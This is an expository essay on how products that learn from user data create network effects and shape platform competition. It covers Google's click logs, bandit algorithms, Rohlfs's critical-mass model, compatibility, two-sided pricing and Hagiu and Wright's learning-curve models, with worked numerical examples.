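# Network effects created by learning algorithms: how platforms compete when products improve with their users

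## What it means for a product to improve with its users

Some products get better because people use them. A search engine, for example, records which results people click and uses those records to rank results for later searches. Map services do much the same with traffic data from drivers, and music services with what their listeners play. If the better product draws more users, and more users bring more data, a firm that gets ahead may pull further ahead. Economists and computer scientists study when this happens, whether it leaves one firm with the whole market, and whether users gain or lose by it.

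### One click

Suppose someone searches Google for "new kettle smells of plastic", skips the first two links, opens the third and does not come back. Google records this in a very large query log called Glue, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described when deciding what Google must do after losing a monopoly case over search. Glue holds the text of the query and its language, the user's location and type of device, the ten links and any maps or images on the page, and what the user did there (clicks, hovers, time spent). One component of Glue, Navboost, adds up the clicks on web results for each query. The court called Navboost a "memorization system" and repeated a witness's description of it as "just a giant table". The click on the third link adds a little to one cell of that table, with no noticeable effect by itself. But if many people who type those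 words skip the first link for the third, the table holds good evidence that the third link answers the question better, and the next person may find it at the top.

The same click can also help train a ranking model. Google trains one, RankEmbed, on a portion of its search logs and on scores from human raters who grade pages. The model matches queries to pages by meaning, even when the words differ, so clicks on one query can improve the results for another that hardly anyone has typed. Google's shorter public explanation is that it turns "aggregated and anonymised interaction data" into signals that help its systems estimate relevance. In both cases, most of the benefit goes to people other than the one who clicked.

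### Network effects, with and without data

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The standard example is the telephone, which is useless if nobody else has one and which the economist Jeffrey Rohlfs analysed in 1974. Kölbel and Kunz (2020), in *Mechanisms of intermediary platforms*, write the condition as an inequality. If U(N) is the benefit to one user when N people use the product, and its technical features stay fixed, then U(N) < U(N*) whenever N < N*. This is a direct network effect. An indirect one works through a second group of people. Uber passengers gain nothing directly from other passengers, but more passengers attract more drivers, and more drivers make the service better for passengers.

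People don't choose a search engine to reach its other users, but a data feedback loop links them, in which users supply data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of learning that can drive such a loop. Google Maps predicts traffic better for every driver when more drivers use it, which is across-user learning. Google's Nest thermostat learns the habits of one household, which is within-user learning. This gives the household a reason to keep its Nest, but its data don't improve the thermostat for other households, so within-user learning alone produces no network effect.

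Across-user learning also differs from a telephone network in its timing. The value of a telephone network depends on who is on it today, while a search engine keeps the improvements it made using clicks from people who have since left. Because those improvements are already in the product, a new user can judge it as it stands, without having to guess where other people will go next, as telephone buyers must. Hagiu and Wright treat that guess as a separate factor and find that users have to make it again under particular conditions, for instance when a product improves while its customers are still using it.

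### Tipping and equilibrium

Whether a feedback loop levels off depends on its feedback strength, meaning how much further market share one extra unit of market share brings. If a firm gains ten points of market share by luck and the feedback strength is 0.5, the extra data improve its product enough to bring in five more points. Those five bring two and a half, and so on, until the firm levels off twenty points above where it started. If the feedback strength is 1.2, the first ten points bring twelve more, and each round is bigger than the last until there are no users left to win.

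In the extreme case the market tips, meaning that it moves towards one firm serving nearly everyone. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), which concerns firms that learn from their robots and other machines in the field, also uses "tipping" for a weaker outcome, in which small early differences in share become persistent advantages. A firm can keep such a lead for years and still serve well short of the whole market.

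Such a process comes to rest at an equilibrium, a state in which no user or firm could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good, and there may be several. Suppose two telephone networks cannot connect to each other, and the second has clearer sound. If everyone is on the first, nobody gains by moving to the second alone, so everyone may stay on the worse network. It would also be an equilibrium for everyone to be on the second. Kölbel and Kunz describe the real-world counterpart as lock-in, where the cost of switching ties users to a provider even though its product is inferior.

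### From data to monopoly in four premises

Hagiu and Wright write in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that many executives and investors believe a data feedback loop will eventually marginalize competitors, a belief the two economists think is usually wrong. Writing out its premises makes it easier to see where it might go wrong.

Premise 1: Users supply data that rivals cannot get elsewhere.

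Premise 2: More data make the product noticeably better.

Premise 3: Users move to the better product.

Premise 4: The lead lasts.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

In web search, user data seem hard to get elsewhere. Google trains Navboost on thirteen months of user data, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia equated to more than seventeen years of data from Microsoft's Bing. By contrast, developers pre-train the models behind chatbots mainly on text from the web. The court found that Google did not use click data for pre-training and that its competitors apparently did not either.

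Exclusive data may still add little. Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data used for its earlier ranking models and got better results. But the court also found that models trained on this small fraction of Google's traffic had contributed directly to its lead in quality. How fast the returns to data shrink has to be measured.

The loop also depends on people choosing the better product. Many use whatever search engine came with their phone or browser, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had secured the key distribution channels through exclusive contracts. Google's dominance is therefore poor evidence for the effect of the loop alone. The court thought network effects had helped Google, but it held that the contracts had unlawfully amplified them.

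Hagiu and Wright show that an entrant with less data can overtake a leader if it can ultimately create more value from the data it gets. Data also become outdated. Google, for example, has to retrain its ranking models on fresh clicks. But ageing alone is unlikely to displace a leader, since the firm with the most users also collects the most fresh data. In a later article on policy, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data, where they exist, are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock users in.

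### Three ways to model the loop

Economists call a quantity exogenous when the modeller fixes it before solving the model, and endogenous when the solution determines it. The same quantity can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another. For example, earlier work took the spread of good and bad posts on a platform as given, but *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) makes it depend on which users stay. In this model, a platform can deteriorate despite its scale once users who care about quality begin to leave.

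The oldest approach to modelling network effects includes the benefit of size directly in users' utility, a measure of how well off a choice leaves them. Each user of a platform gets its basic quality plus a bonus that grows with its market share. The network effect is exogenous, meaning that the modeller fixes its size in advance. Such a model can show what would follow from a strong or weak effect, but not whether the effect exists, because it assumes the effect from the start. Applied to search, it also assumes that the data are exclusive and that they improve the product.

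Another approach assumes a learning curve, a function giving product quality for each amount of user data. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a firm's product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without any learning, N measures how many customers the firm has served in the past, and f is the learning curve, which rises until more data no longer improves the product. A firm's size matters only through the data it provides, so the model can be used to study what happens if two firms have different curves, or if a regulator makes the leader hand over its data. Hagiu and Wright say that network effects can arise endogenously here, which is right in the sense that the model doesn't assume them in users' utility. But the learning curve is still exogenous. Two firms with the same curve and the same N offer the same improvement, so the model cannot represent one having collected more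 informative data than the other.

The remaining approach models the algorithm. In *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020), two firms face the same learning problem. Users arrive one at a time and pick a firm, and each firm observes only what happens with its own users. The model does not assume a learning curve or a bonus for size. Both emerge from what the algorithms do with the data and where the users go, so the network effect is fully endogenous. This approach lets the quality of a firm's data depend on how the firm gathers it, but the model simplifies a good deal elsewhere. Firms compete on quality and never on price, and users do not look ahead.

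### Two pages and a thousand visitors

The learning problem in that model is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Someone must choose repeatedly among options of unknown value and sees only the chosen option's result. A bandit algorithm is a rule for making those choices while learning from the results.

A search engine might have two possible result pages for a common query. Page A gets a click from 50% of visitors and page B from 70%, but the engineers know neither figure. A thousand visitors come, and each sees one page.

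A simple rule is to show each page once and then always show the one with the better record. This is a greedy algorithm, one that always picks the option that looks best now. Suppose the first visitor sees A and clicks, and the second sees B and does not. A's record is one out of one, and B's is zero out of one. A's record may fall later, but never to zero, so the rule never shows B again and all 998 remaining visitors get the worse page. The chance of this bad start is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%.

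Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best option from the start. For T visitors, it equals T times the best page's click rate, minus the algorithm's expected number of clicks. After the bad start, 999 visitors see A instead of B, at an expected loss of 0.2 clicks each, or about 200 in total. Since the bad start has a 15% chance of happening, it adds about 30 clicks to expected regret. With ten thousand visitors, it adds about 300.

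The remedy is exploration, which means trying an option that looks worse now in order to learn about it. The engineers could show each page to 100 visitors and then settle on the winner. Showing A to 100 visitors loses 20 clicks, but the algorithm then settles on the wrong page less than one time in 400, so the total loss is little more than 20 clicks whether one thousand visitors come or ten thousand. A trial this short works because the gap between the pages is wide. If B were only slightly better, the engineers would need far more than 100 visitors per page, and they do not know the gap in advance.

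Better algorithms therefore adjust their exploration as results come in. One such algorithm, UCB1, estimates a range that probably contains each page's true click rate, then shows the page whose range has the highest upper end. A page with few trials has a wide range, so UCB1 tries it again, unlike a page with a long, poor record. After the bad start above, UCB1 would soon return to B.

Over long periods the differences are very large. Aridor and colleagues report that, on a wide variety of problems, a greedy algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of visitors, T. Algorithms that explore in separate rounds can limit regret to about T^(2/3), and those that adapt their exploration can limit it to about the square root of T. For a million visitors, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, regret would be 1,000,000, 10,000 and 1,000 respectively.

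This arithmetic assumes that visitors keep coming whichever page they see. When a rival is one click away, a visitor who is shown the worse page as an experiment may leave for good. Exploration then reduces the platform's data as well as its clicks. Aridor and colleagues describe how this can end in a "death spiral", in which the platform learns more slowly than its competitor, looks worse by comparison, and loses more of the users it needs to catch up.

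## Network effects assumed in advance

Models that assume a benefit of size from the start include neither data nor algorithms, but they produced most of the ideas people still use when arguing about platforms.

### Critical mass

In the early 1970s, Jeffrey Rohlfs of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, studied how to launch a new service such as video calling. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) introduces a reprint of the resulting paper. In the simplest model in Rohlfs's paper, subscribers care how many other people are on the service but not who they are. If a fraction f of the population subscribes, the service is worth f × w to a person, where w is what that person would pay if everybody were on it. Rohlfs assumed that w was spread evenly across the population between 0 and 100.

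People subscribe if f × w is at least the price, p. In equilibrium the least keen subscriber has w = 100(1 − f) and is only just willing to pay. The price and the number of subscribers must therefore satisfy p = 100f(1 − f).

At a price of 16, this equation has two solutions, f = 20% and f = 80%. Zero is also an equilibrium, since nobody wants a telephone service with no one on it. The 20% equilibrium is unstable. If subscription falls below 20%, the service becomes less valuable to the remaining subscribers, and more of them leave until nobody remains. If it rises above 20%, more people join until 80% of the population has subscribed. Rohlfs called this 20% threshold the critical mass.

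At any price above 25, the network ends up with no users. Suppose everyone has the service and the price is 26. The 26% of people with the lowest w leave. The service is then worth less to the remaining 74%, so the share of people using it falls to 65%, then 60%, and eventually to zero, although 74% of the population would have paid if everyone else had stayed.

Rohlfs considered two ways to get a service past its critical mass. The seller could give it free to a chosen group for a limited time, or start with a low price and raise it as people join. A giveaway that stops short of the critical mass achieves nothing. Rohlfs also doubted that people care only about how many others have the service. If each person wants it once three of their five main contacts have it, a seller can sign up one circle of friends at a time. Schmalensee remarks that Facebook's university-by-university launch could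 have come from this part of Rohlfs's paper. Facebook later overtook MySpace, which had the larger network at first.

In Rohlfs's 1974 model, subscribers rent the service and can leave at any time, so they don't need to predict what others will do. Schmalensee thinks this makes the model a better guide to many internet services than later work, which mostly concerned purchases that committed people for years.

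### Expectations and compatibility

A person buying a video recorder in 1985 had to predict how many other people would buy the same format, because that affected how many films would appear in it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built their model around this kind of prediction. Consumers first form expectations about the size of each network. Firms then choose how much to sell, taking those expectations as given, and prices adjust until the market clears. A consumer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is a basic taste for the product, which differs between people, and v(y) is the benefit of a network with y expected users. The only restriction on expectations is that they must come true in equilibrium.

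For example, suppose two firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make, the values of r are evenly spaced below a maximum of 1, and v(y) = 2√y. If everyone expects the firms to do equally well, each sells 1 unit at a price of 1. If everyone expects firm 1 to take the market, it sells 1.87 units at a price of 1.87, and firm 2 would have to pay people 0.87 each to take its identical product. Either expectation comes true if everyone holds it. Katz and Shapiro suggest that a reputation for leading markets may explain IBM's rapid rise in personal computers.

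Firms can escape this dependence on beliefs by making their products compatible, so that every buyer benefits from both firms' customers. Only one equilibrium then remains, in which the firms share the market equally. In the example, the three outcomes compare as follows (users' surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid).

| Outcome | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Users' surplus |
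|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, users expect firm 1 to dominate | 3.48 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Incompatible, users expect an equal split | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Compatible | 2.19 | 2.19 | 4.38 |

Two equal firms would both choose compatibility if it cost little. Compatibility would reduce a dominant firm's profit by more than a third, even though its rival and its own customers would gain more than it lost. Katz and Shapiro find more generally that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while weaker firms tend to want it. The leader can veto compatibility if it requires a joint standard, but would need help from patents or the courts to stop a small firm from building an adapter by itself. The small firm may be too eager to build one from society's point of view, because part of its gain is business taken from the leader.

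Compatibility matters less if users can move together to whichever product is best. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that an industry cannot get stuck with an inferior standard if its firms have identical preferences and complete information. The last firm to decide will switch if the others have, so the firm before it can switch safely, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier firm. When firms are unsure how much the others want the new standard, each may wait for another to move first, and the old standard can survive even though they would all prefer to switch, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

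A year later, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) took into account people who already own the old product. Early switchers suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, which again favours the old standard. But they also ignore the harm they do to the owners they leave behind, so an industry can change standards too readily as well as too slowly. Firms can use timing to gain some influence over the result, and a temporary price cut can keep an entrant out permanently.

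The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that this literature exaggerates the danger, because ownership and contracts can solve many of the supposed failures. The owner of a better network, for instance, can pay early users to join and recover the money later, much as Rohlfs's seller does with a low introductory price. The objection is fair where one firm owns the network and can afford the losses. It is weaker if nobody knows in advance how many users will be enough, and Rohlfs warned that the promotional costs might be ruinous.

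### Charging one side to attract the other

Many platforms serve two groups that want to trade with each other, such as shoppers and merchants on a payment card network. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) analysed how such a platform should divide its charges between the two groups. In its basic model, a purchase is made by card only if both the buyer and the merchant want to use one, so the number of card purchases is proportional to the share of willing buyers times the share of willing merchants. If the platform charges buyers p_B and merchants p_S per purchase, and each purchase costs it c, its profit is proportional to (p_B + p_S − c) × D_B(p_B) × D_S(p_S), where D_B and D_S are the two shares.

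Suppose paying by card instead of cash is worth between −$1 and $1 to buyers and between $0 and $3 to merchants, with values spread evenly across each range, and each card purchase costs the platform $1. The platform profits most by charging buyers nothing and merchants $2 per purchase. Half of the buyers and a third of the merchants then use the card. Charging each side $1 would bring in the same $2 per purchase, but no buyer would gain from using the card, so there would be no card purchases. If merchants' benefits ran up to $4.50, the platform would profit most by paying buyers 50 cents per purchase and charging merchants $3. A platform can therefore set prices below cost, or even below zero, as part of ordinary profit-seeking, as Evans and Schmalensee (2007) also point out in *The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms*.

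The favoured side differs by industry. Rochet and Tirole note that games console makers treated players as the loss leader and earned their money from game developers, while computer operating system makers helped developers and earned their money from users. In *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, Armstrong finds that one of the main influences on prices is how much each group benefits from the other.

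Competition also depends on whether people use several platforms at once. If most American Express customers also carry a Visa card, a merchant can refuse American Express without losing many sales, so Visa has more reason to cut its charges to merchants. Armstrong studies what he calls competing bottlenecks, in which one group wants to join every platform. Search advertising can fit this description. An advertiser may buy space on several search engines, but it can reach a person who uses just one of them only through that engine. Each search engine then has a strong reason to compete for searchers and charge advertisers for access to them, so these models would predict free search.

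### The simplest duopoly

If the product is free to users, two platforms compete for them on quality and size. The standard way to model this places users evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with platform A at one end and platform B at the other. A user's position represents taste. Someone at position x loses θx by using A and θ(1 − x) by using B, so θ measures how much people care which platform they use. Each platform also gives its users a benefit of β times its market share. Let ΔQ be A's lead in basic quality and s its market share. The user at position s is indifferent between the platforms, which means that

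ΔQ + βs − θs = β(1 − s) − θ(1 − s).

Solving for s gives

s = 1/2 + ΔQ / (2(θ − β)).

*When does quality beat data* (Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel, 2026) uses the same set-up in a longer model. The market shares in that model reduce to this formula if neither platform holds data from earlier periods.

Suppose users expect A to have some share s and choose accordingly. The share that actually picks A is then 1/2 + [ΔQ + β(2s − 1)]/(2θ). If the expected share rises by one percentage point, the actual share rises by β/θ points. This ratio, the feedback strength, can be high because size is very valuable to users or because they hardly care which platform they use. With β = 0.5, it is 0.5 if θ = 1, but 1.25 if the platforms become more alike and θ falls to 0.4.

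With θ = 1 and a quality lead of 0.1, A's share depends on β as follows.

| β | Feedback strength, β/θ | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

Without feedback, A's higher quality would give it 55% of users, five points above an equal split. Feedback multiplies those five points by 1/(1 − β/θ), where β/θ is the feedback strength. The multiplier is 2 at a strength of 0.5, 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9, where B has no users. So a market can tip with a feedback strength below 1, provided one product is better.

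When β exceeds θ, the formula no longer gives the outcome. At β = 1.2 it gives 25% for A, which is a critical mass like the one in Rohlfs's model and doesn't mean that the better platform does worse. If users expect A's share to be above 25%, it grows until A serves everyone, and if they expect it to be below, everyone ends up on B, so the two platforms can't stably divide the market.

A worse product can lose the whole market even when the feedback strength β is above 1. If everyone uses B, the user who likes A most would gain ΔQ = 0.1 in quality and θ = 1 from a better match by switching, but would lose the network benefit β. That user stays only if β is greater than 1.1. In general, B can hold the whole market only if β − θ is greater than ΔQ. When β is between 0.9 and 1.1, everyone chooses A, whatever they expected at the start.

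Compatibility removes the feedback here too. If users of both platforms benefit from the whole market's size, β adds the same amount to each side of the comparison and cancels out, so A's share returns to 0.55.

### What a fixed β leaves out

*The Economics of networks* (Economides, 1996) distinguishes results that depend on how an industry works internally from results that don't. The duopoly formula is a result that doesn't. It treats a telephone network and a search engine alike if they have the same β, even though the telephone network improves because more users can reach each other and the search engine improves because it learns from their clicks. Ignoring this difference does no harm as long as β stays the same when something else in the market changes, but there are several reasons to expect that it won't for products that learn.

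The benefit of size may level off. Suppose each extra unit of market share is worth 1.2, as in the tipping example, but only up to a 30% share. With θ = 1 and a quality lead of 0.1 for A, the market now always settles at 55% for A and 45% for B, because both platforms already have the full benefit at those sizes. An economist who measured β from small platforms and assumed it was constant would wrongly predict a monopoly. The error comes from the constant β, which not every model that assumes a network effect uses. Katz and Shapiro let v(y) flatten as the network grows, though they assumed this shape rather than deriving it from the firms' behavior.

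Assuming network effects in advance also leaves out time. A benefit that depends on current market share fits a telephone network, but a search engine keeps what it learned from past users, so two search engines with equal shares today may differ greatly in quality.

The firm's own decisions are even harder to include in the model. With a fixed β, a search engine gets the same benefit whether it explores different result pages or settles on one after two visitors, because the benefit depends only on the number of users. β also stays the same if a rival appears and the firm becomes reluctant to experiment, even though the amount it learns from each user might then change.

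Still, the shortcut has advantages. It reduces a market to a formula short enough to check by hand, and it separates the effect of size from the effects of quality and taste. Economists still use it for problems that would otherwise be unmanageable. In *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (2025), for example, Peitz and Sato assume network effects within and between two groups of users so that they can study competition among several unequal platforms. The assumption is also close to the truth in telephony and messaging, where people join to reach other users. Rohlfs thought that counting users was too simple even there, since most people mainly want to reach a few friends, but he didn't need to explain why a telephone is worth more when those friends have one.

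## Learning from customers as a curve

Much of what a platform learns from its users is an average, such as how often people click a link or how long a road takes to drive. The statistics of averages alone can explain why such a product improves as it gains users, and how quickly the gain from each additional user shrinks.

### What one more user adds

Suppose a map service wants to predict the driving time on one road. Each trip gives a noisy reading of the true average, because some drivers meet a red light and others don't. Let σ² be the variance of one reading, meaning its average squared distance from the true average. When the service averages n independent readings, their errors partly cancel, and the variance falls to σ²/n. If a wrong prediction costs each user the square of the error, the service is worth

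Q − σ²/n

to each user on average, where Q is the value of a perfect prediction. One more user raises this by σ²/n − σ²/(n + 1), which is about σ²/n². Ten times the users therefore cut the gain from one more user about a hundredfold. With σ² = 100, the figures are as follows.

| Users, n | Loss from errors, σ²/n | Gain from one more user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

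With a fixed β, a platform with 90% of users leads a platform with 10% by 0.8β, whether the market has a thousand users or a million. With the learning curve, a service with 900 users leads one with 100 by 0.89, but a service with 9,000 leads one with 1,000 by only 0.089. To match the curve near an equal split of M users, β would have to be 4σ²/M, which shrinks as the market grows. The curve is steepest at the start, which hurts firms with very few users the most.

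The formula applies to a single average that doesn't change. A map service estimates a separate average for each road and hour, and it may have a million drivers in total but only three on a mountain road at night. So its overall quality can keep improving long after its predictions for busy roads have stopped getting better.

### Learning by doing

Economists first studied learning curves in production, where experience lowers cost. An aircraft factory usually needs fewer hours of work for its hundredth plane than for its tenth. Lower costs allow a lower price, which brings more sales and more experience.

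*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two such firms that sell different products to one buyer after another and don't know exactly what each buyer prefers. If the firms care very little or very much about future profits, the leading firm is more likely to win the next sale, and its chances rise as its lead grows. But Cabral and Riordan also constructed cases in which neither is true, so a firm that gets ahead doesn't always tend to pull further ahead, even though experience lowers its costs.

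When a longer lead does improve the leader's chances, the firms would be better off if neither could learn, although society gains from the learning. Each firm cuts its price to win experience, and the firms lose more from the price cuts than they gain from the experience. A firm may therefore sell below cost just to learn. *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (Cabral and Riordan, 1997) finds that a price below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of predation, the practice of cutting prices to drive out a rival.

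### Hagiu and Wright's model

Hagiu and Wright adapted this approach to products that improve with customer data, first in a 2020 draft and then in a later version published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2023. In their model, learning raises what customers will pay instead of lowering the firm's cost. A firm that pulls ahead can therefore raise its price over time, whereas a manufacturer with falling costs would lower it.

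An incumbent, I, and an entrant, E, compete over an endless series of periods. As before, a product is worth s + f(N), its standalone value plus what the firm has learned. N is now the number of periods the firm has won, and each firm has its own s and f. In the basic version, all learning is across users and works like this:

1. Both firms set a price. Each unit costs them c to produce.
2. Customers compare what the two products are worth today, minus their prices, and each buys one. Since all customers are alike, they all choose the same firm.
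3. The winning firm learns from its sales, and its product is better in the next period.

Everyone knows both curves. The firms value a dollar of profit next period at δ dollars today, where δ is between 0 and 1. Customers have no reason to look ahead, because each is too small to affect what either firm learns and can switch at no cost next period.

To find the winner, let A be the weighted average of what a firm's learning would be worth if it won every period from now on:

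A = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …].

The entrant wins every period if s_E + A_E is at least s_I + A_I, and otherwise the incumbent does. Hagiu and Wright measure the incumbent's competitive advantage by A_I − A_E, the lead in standalone value that the entrant needs to win.

For example, suppose the two standalone values are equal and the incumbent has finished learning, which adds 10 to its product's value. The entrant has a better algorithm but no data yet. The entrant's learning adds 0 now, 6 after one period of sales and 12 after two. With δ = 0.9, the discounted average of these gains is 10.26, above the incumbent's 10, so the entrant wins from the start even though its product is worse at first.

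| Period | Incumbent's learning | Entrant's learning | Entrant's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | c − 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | c − 4 |
| 3 onwards | 10 | 12 | c + 2 |

The incumbent's best offer is to sell its product at cost. To match that offer, the entrant loses 10 per customer in the first period and 4 in the second, but it earns 2 in every later period, and the total is worth 2.6 today. If δ were 0.8, the later profits would be worth less today, so the total would be −6.8 and the incumbent would keep the market.

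### Efficient, but not always good for customers

In this example, the entrant's profit or loss in each period equals the difference in value between the two products, so it can make money overall only if customers' use of its product creates more total value than use of the other product. Hagiu and Wright prove that the efficient firm wins in general, even when the loser also sells below cost to compete. The result can fail if the market has a known last period.

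The efficiency result also fails if both products must be free. Everyone would then choose the product worth 10 over the one worth 0, and the entrant would never get the data it needs. Search engines are free to use, so the result is a poor guide to them unless a rival can compensate users in some other way. This weakens Hagiu and Wright's view, based partly on the efficiency result, that data are less likely than ordinary network effects to lock users in.

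Customers may get nothing from the winner's learning, even when the efficient firm wins. In the example, they receive the same net benefit in period 3 as in period 1, because the entrant raises its price as fast as its product improves. Customers can even end up worse off as the leader learns. If the firm that is behind sells below cost to keep competing, the leader has to offer customers a good deal too. As the leader learns more, its rival gives up these discounts and the leader's deal gets worse. In this extreme form of competition, the loser's offer determines everything customers receive. Hagiu and Wright expect customers to share some of the gains in a more general model, but they think the loss of the rival's discounts would still matter.

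### How the shape of the curve affects the lead

A learning curve protects a leader only if learning raises the product's value to customers enough. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of smart televisions, which can collect a great deal of data on what people watch. Buyers care much more about picture quality and screen size than about recommendations, so the data give established brands little advantage.

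The curve must also keep rising. If most of the value comes from the first small amount of data, an entrant soon gets close to the leader, even if both curves end at the same height. The curve should measure value to customers, which need not rise in step with accuracy. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data and need far more to reach 99.99%. The accuracy curve flattens early, but the last few percentage points may make the system safe enough to sell. In that case, its value to customers stays low for a long time and rises steeply near the end.

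N counts only data that help with the task. In 2015, Dennis Mortensen, founder of the email scheduling company x.ai, argued that Google had no data set for scheduling meetings with a software agent, despite running Gmail and Google Calendar. Google's records contained no examples of people replying to such an agent. Mortensen had an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument is sound for learning how people respond to the agent. It's weaker for other parts of the job, such as understanding emails.

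Hagiu and Wright study the effect of shape using a curve that is flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. They assume both firms have this curve and the incumbent has more data. If neither firm has reached the rising part, a technology that lets both start learning sooner helps the incumbent, because its lead becomes useful earlier. If both are already on the rising part, bringing both closer to the top helps the entrant, because the incumbent has less time left to benefit from its lead.

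More valuable new data can therefore shrink the incumbent's advantage. Suppose each period of sales adds 1 to a product's value, up to a maximum of 4. The incumbent has reached 3, the entrant has reached 1, and δ = 0.9. The entrant then needs a lead of 0.46 in standalone value to win. If each new period of data adds 2 instead, with the same maximum, the incumbent still takes one period to finish learning, but the entrant takes two rather than three, and the lead it needs falls to 0.29.

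The result changes if old data also become more valuable. If the value of all data doubles, and the maximum doubles with it, the lead the entrant needs also doubles, to 0.92. The 2020 draft considers this kind of change and finds that it helps a firm further along the same curve. Halaburda and colleagues report that the result for new data is in the published version. Their 2026 model, in which users have different tastes, reverses that result.

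### Within-user learning as a switching cost

In the thermostat version of the model, N counts how often one customer has used the product, and the firms can offer each customer a different price. There is no network effect, but a customer who leaves gives up a product that has adapted to them for one that hasn't. This loss grows with use until the product has nothing more to learn.

Hagiu and Wright find that the condition for winning is the same with within-user learning as with across-user learning, but for a different reason. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that a household's current thermostat is worth 10 to it, while a new one would be worth 0, then 6, then 12. A household that looks ahead would choose the new one even if both were free, because its own use would improve the product later. With across-user learning, one person's choice has no noticeable effect on the later product,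 so an entrant must pay people to choose its product.

The winning firm also earns less from within-user learning than from across-user learning. Each period a household spends with the winner makes the rival a weaker alternative for that household, so the household can expect a worse deal later. A household that foresees this will demand a lower price at the start. With across-user learning, no single customer can affect the rival's position, so none has a reason to ask for compensation. If customers don't look ahead, they lose this advantage, and both kinds of learning lead to the same prices.

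### When other people's choices matter

Across-user learning creates a network effect, but customers in the basic model don't have to guess what other people will do. Pruefer and Schottmueller (2021) likewise treat tipping driven by expectations and tipping driven by data as separate problems.

Hagiu and Wright identify three situations in which expectations do matter:

| Type of learning | Network effect? | Do expectations about others matter? |
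|---|---|---|
| Within-user only | No | No |
| Across-user only, with improvements arriving next period | Yes, from past users to later ones | No |
| Across-user, and the product improves while people are using it | Yes | Yes |
| Across-user, and people buy once and keep the product | Yes | Yes |
| Across-user and within-user together | Yes | Yes |

If a product improves during use, its value depends on who else chooses it now. When customers expect everyone to stay with the incumbent, they judge the entrant to be one period of learning further behind than if they all switched together. The incumbent can then win when it shouldn't. This matters most for an entrant with a lot left to learn, at least if its learning curve flattens as it rises. One-time purchases have a similar effect, because a customer who later wants the other product has to pay again.

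The effect of combining across-user and within-user learning is less obvious, because expectations matter even if both products are free and people can switch at any time. Suppose products A and B both start with no data. Once everyone has used a product, their data add 4 to its value. Once a person has used it, their own data add another 3 for them. Without data, B is worth 2 more than A, but everyone expects everyone else to use A.

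Someone could try B for one period and then join the others on A. This gains 2 immediately, but A has not yet learned that person's habits, so they lose 3 in the next period, which is equivalent to losing 2.7 today if δ = 0.9. Moving to B permanently gains 2 in every period but loses 4 in every period after the first. Neither is worthwhile, so everyone uses A, although they would all be better off on B.

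This requires both kinds of learning. Without within-user learning, people could use B now and switch to A later without losing anything, so nobody would start with A. Nobody would care what other people chose if there were no across-user learning.

Hagiu and Wright's 2020 draft concludes that Google probably benefits from expectations in this way, even though trying Bing costs nothing. But Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, lists Google search among products for which coordination between users is irrelevant, because the products learn from past use or people use them only briefly at a time. The later view seems more plausible for most searches. The draft's argument works only if personal search history is valuable and people think about which search engine others will improve. Hagiu and Wright point out that customers are less likely to understand a benefit that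 comes through data than one that comes from meeting other users.

### A thermostat, a map and a music service

You can classify a product by asking what would happen to it if the firm deleted everyone else's data, and what would happen if the firm deleted yours.

A smart thermostat would work about as well without data from other households. If it lost its own household's data, it would have to relearn the temperatures people there like at different times of day, but it would do so quickly, so a household loses little by switching to another brand. Hagiu and Wright think this helps explain why Nest, the first producer of smart thermostats, now faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell.

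A map service would lose its traffic information without other drivers, though deleting one driver's history would make little difference. Past trips show how busy a road usually is, but a new traffic jam shows up only if people are driving there now. Users therefore benefit from having others on the service at the same time, which makes a map service with live traffic more like a telephone network than a search engine is. Expectations about how many others will use the service still matter less than they do for telephones, since a driver can use a different map for the next trip.

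A music recommender needs both kinds of data. It uses other people's listening to find songs that go together, and the listener's own history to choose among them. A listener who switches to a smaller service can therefore get worse recommendations, because the new service has less data from other people and lacks the listener's history. Copying that history to the new service would solve only the second problem. Hagiu and Wright count playlists that users make for each other as an ordinary network effect, because users share information directly and the firm doesn't have to learn anything.

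### When sharing data hurts customers

Hagiu and Wright show that making the leader share its data with a rival may not help customers. The data could improve the rival's offer, and customers receive only what the losing firm can offer, but a rival that expects to receive the data has less reason to compete for customers now.

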